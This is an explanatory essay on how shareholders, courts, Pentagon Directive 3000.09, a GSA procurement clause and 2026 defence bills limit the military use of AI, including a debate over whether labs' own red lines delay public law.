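Alphabet was publicly listed long before the Pentagon deal, but its outside shareholders have little control over it. Investors asked the company for more oversight in 2026 but could not force it to agree. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that give them just over half of the votes, so they can defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supports it.

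Founders' voting control also makes the published results of shareholder votes misleading. If the founders hold 51 per cent of the votes and oppose a proposal that gets 20 per cent, about 41 per cent of the other shareholders' votes were in favour. A board might take that seriously, but most such proposals are only advisory.

Amazon has no such controlling founders' shares, but a similar campaign failed there too. In May 2019 a shareholder proposal to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board found that the technology did not threaten civil rights won about 2 per cent of the vote. A milder proposal for an independent study won about 28 per cent. Amazon paused sales to police a year later, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so public anger seems to have achieved more than the vote.

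### The Abu Ghraib verdict

Courts can make a company pay for harm regardless of what its shareholders want. Alex Turner, in his case for a review body, cites the $42 million verdict in *Al Shimari v. CACI*. In that case, which began in 2008, three Iraqis whom the US military had held at Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI, which supplied civilian interrogators there. In November 2024 a jury in Virginia found that the company had conspired with soldiers to mistreat the men, and awarded each of them $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

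The case shows that working for the military does not automatically protect a contractor from liability. CACI argued that the Army had controlled its interrogators, and the jury disagreed. But the plaintiffs had evidence about particular CACI employees at a particular prison, some of it from the Army's own investigations. They also used the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. An American illegally watched by the Pentagon could not use it.

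An AI lab is more like a company that supplies a dangerous product. In *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), Kurdish victims of Saddam Hussein's chemical attacks sued an American company that had sold an ingredient of mustard gas. The appeals court that later upheld the CACI verdict rejected their claim, holding that they had to show the company intended to help the attacks, not just that it knew about them. Victims of an air strike would find it very hard to show that Google wanted the military to break the law.

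OpenAI may be somewhat more exposed to liability than Google because its security-cleared engineers help military users directly. If one of them helped build a target list knowing it was illegal, the case would look more like CACI's. A lab that cannot see how the military uses its model faces less legal risk, so liability could discourage the monitoring needed to enforce a red line.

Another legal rule gives labs a reason to warn the Pentagon about dangers, though it does not oblige them to stop selling. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier can often escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. If a lab's researchers found that a model misidentified civilians and the lab did not tell the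 government, it would risk losing this defence.

### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules apply to the people who use the weapons, whoever supplied the software. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons. According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" means that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

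According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development. A slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military uses it. Any of these officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review for an "urgent military need".

Congress has made it harder to waive or change the directive secretly. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing it, and must report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defence act for 2026 also requires it to notify the committees of every waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, explain the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last.

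These rules make the directive more transparent than most company safeguards, but the Pentagon can still weaken it. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an updated version within 90 days and told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, Small Wars Journal reports.

The House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend the directive from weapons to the software that helps officers plan attacks. Its draft would require the Pentagon to set rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including the choice of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

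### The civilian purchasing clause

While the Pentagon negotiated with individual labs, the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to remove vendors' restrictions through a standard clause for civilian agencies. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would make the licence for "any lawful Government purpose" irrevocable for the length of the contract. The AI could not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although the vendor would not have to retrain it. The clause would override any conflicting company policy.

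Tillipman's *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026) points out that vendors often make a model refuse because they do not trust its answers. Removing those refusals could violate the draft's requirement for truthful answers. The draft also made the contractor responsible for any lab whose model it used. A small firm selling a document tool built on Claude would have had to answer for Anthropic's compliance, and could have faced triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government.

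Another provision would have weakened monitoring by letting vendors' staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. A lab would have had trouble justifying access to check whether an agency was crossing a red line.

After industry objected, GSA published a much narrower version in June. It limits the licence to the purposes of each contract. According to Crowell & Moring, it also requires the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a breach of the rules on political bias before ending the contract over it. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, welcomed the changes but found that the clause still did not explain which usage records count as government data. She lists patterns of refusals among the records that might reveal what an agency is doing. A lab that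 counted refusals to look for misuse could therefore be using government data for a forbidden purpose.

The June text was still a proposal, and GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until 3 August. Even a final clause would not govern the labs' classified deals, which the Pentagon negotiated directly. But the episode shows an advantage of making rules in public. Companies and scholars could read GSA's terms, criticise them and get them changed, whereas Hegseth imposed "any lawful use" by memo.

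### The defence bills of 2026

A statute would be the hardest limit to remove, because neither a company nor the president can repeal one alone. In 2026, members of Congress proposed several, and most of the sponsors were Democrats who hoped to add their ideas to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this act every year, so its provisions have a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill.

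| Proposal | What it would do | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand's bill | Ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons | The Senate committee left this ban out |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Require a human decision to fire deadly autonomous weapons or launch nuclear weapons, and forbid AI spying on Americans | The committee adopted weaker language on surveillance |
| Schiff's HALO Act | Set design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons | Referred to the Senate committee |
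| Kelly and Subramanyam's bill | Keep people responsible for lethal force | The committee used large parts of it |
| Coons and Reed's bill | Set rules for autonomous weapons and military AI | The committee adopted most of it |

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would turn the directive's review process into law and partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record its target data and the logic behind its target selection. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

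The Kelly provision is weaker than the guarantee of human authority over lethal force that O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. A commander can bear "ultimate human responsibility" for a weapon that chooses its own targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had asked both chambers' committees to give service members the final decision on using autonomous weapons.

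The required records would be an improvement, because an investigator could use them to find out why a weapon attacked a particular target. But the Pentagon would test the systems itself, through an office whose budget it proposed to cut by two-thirds. Congress would be the main enforcer, through hearings and its control of funding, but it does not always follow up. The previous year's act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee existed, and the act did not require the Pentagon to report setting it up.

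Definitions can also leave gaps. The same act orders the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, including for compliance with ethical principles. A system with fewer than 500 users a year does not count as major, so a powerful model in a small intelligence unit could go unassessed.

On surveillance, the Senate text is less specific than the rival Democratic bills, and Congress has already failed to close the best-known gap, which lets agencies buy personal data without a warrant. The House voted to end the practice in April 2024, but the bill died in the Senate. Ordinary people would also struggle to enforce a ban. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Someone whose name appears in a classified AI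 search would have the same problem.

None of the Senate provisions that the Arms Control Association describes would protect a vendor that refuses the Pentagon's terms. Congress could provide that protection by amending section 4713, the statute under which Anthropic remains excluded, to cover only foreign adversaries or companies that intend sabotage. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, but it could not treat a disagreement over terms as a security threat.

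The committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly and Slotkin voted against it, despite supporting its AI provisions. The House passed its own version in July while the Senate's was stalled, according to *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (Breaking Defense, 2026). A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 8 December. That text was still a bill, so the June provisions are better evidence of what a committee would accept than of what the Pentagon must do.

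### Banning the sale instead of the use

In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) suggest that Congress regulate what contractors may sell. It could bar them from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or make the Pentagon certify that it does not use their AI for those purposes. In 2018, Congress similarly restricted government purchases from certain Chinese telecommunications companies, and agencies wrote detailed rules to carry out the restrictions.

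If contractors also had to certify their own compliance, the law could give internal ethics advocates a tool they now lack. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who knows that a company has lied to the government to get paid can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. An engineer who knew that a lab had built a forbidden surveillance tool might then be able to sue. Secrecy would still make the case difficult, and the government can ask a judge to dismiss it. The engineer would also need to know what the lab had built, which is easier to learn than how the Pentagon used it.

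### Whether company limits delay public law

Gantt calls it "reverse regulation" when a private company decides how the government may use an important technology. He agrees with Anthropic's red lines but thinks elected representatives should draw them. He also argues that when a company succeeds in setting a limit, it can prevent a better one. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, nobody would have protested or held a hearing, and voters would have learned less about what the administration wanted to do with AI.

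Anthropic's two bans may have done more for legislation by provoking a public dispute than they would have done by staying in force without one. They were in force for about two years, and Congress passed no equivalent. The bills of June 2026 came after the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for keeping the bans. But there would have been no dispute if Anthropic had never had the bans or had agreed to drop them.

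Gantt's opponents reply that Congress is too dysfunctional to wait for. He answers that "the illusion of protection is more dangerous than its visible absence". He cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the FBI and CIA. That history also supports his opponents, because the FBI had been spying on political activists for decades before the inquiry, and the law came too late to protect them. A company that had refused to help in the meantime would have protected some of them from being spied on.

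Much of Gantt's objection is to limits that are secret or that people mistake for law, and companies could address both problems. A lab could publish its limits, report any change to Congress and state plainly what it cannot monitor. Voters would then know that they were relying on a company's promise. Anthropic seems to accept that such a promise is second best. When the government made it disable its newest models in June, the company asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".
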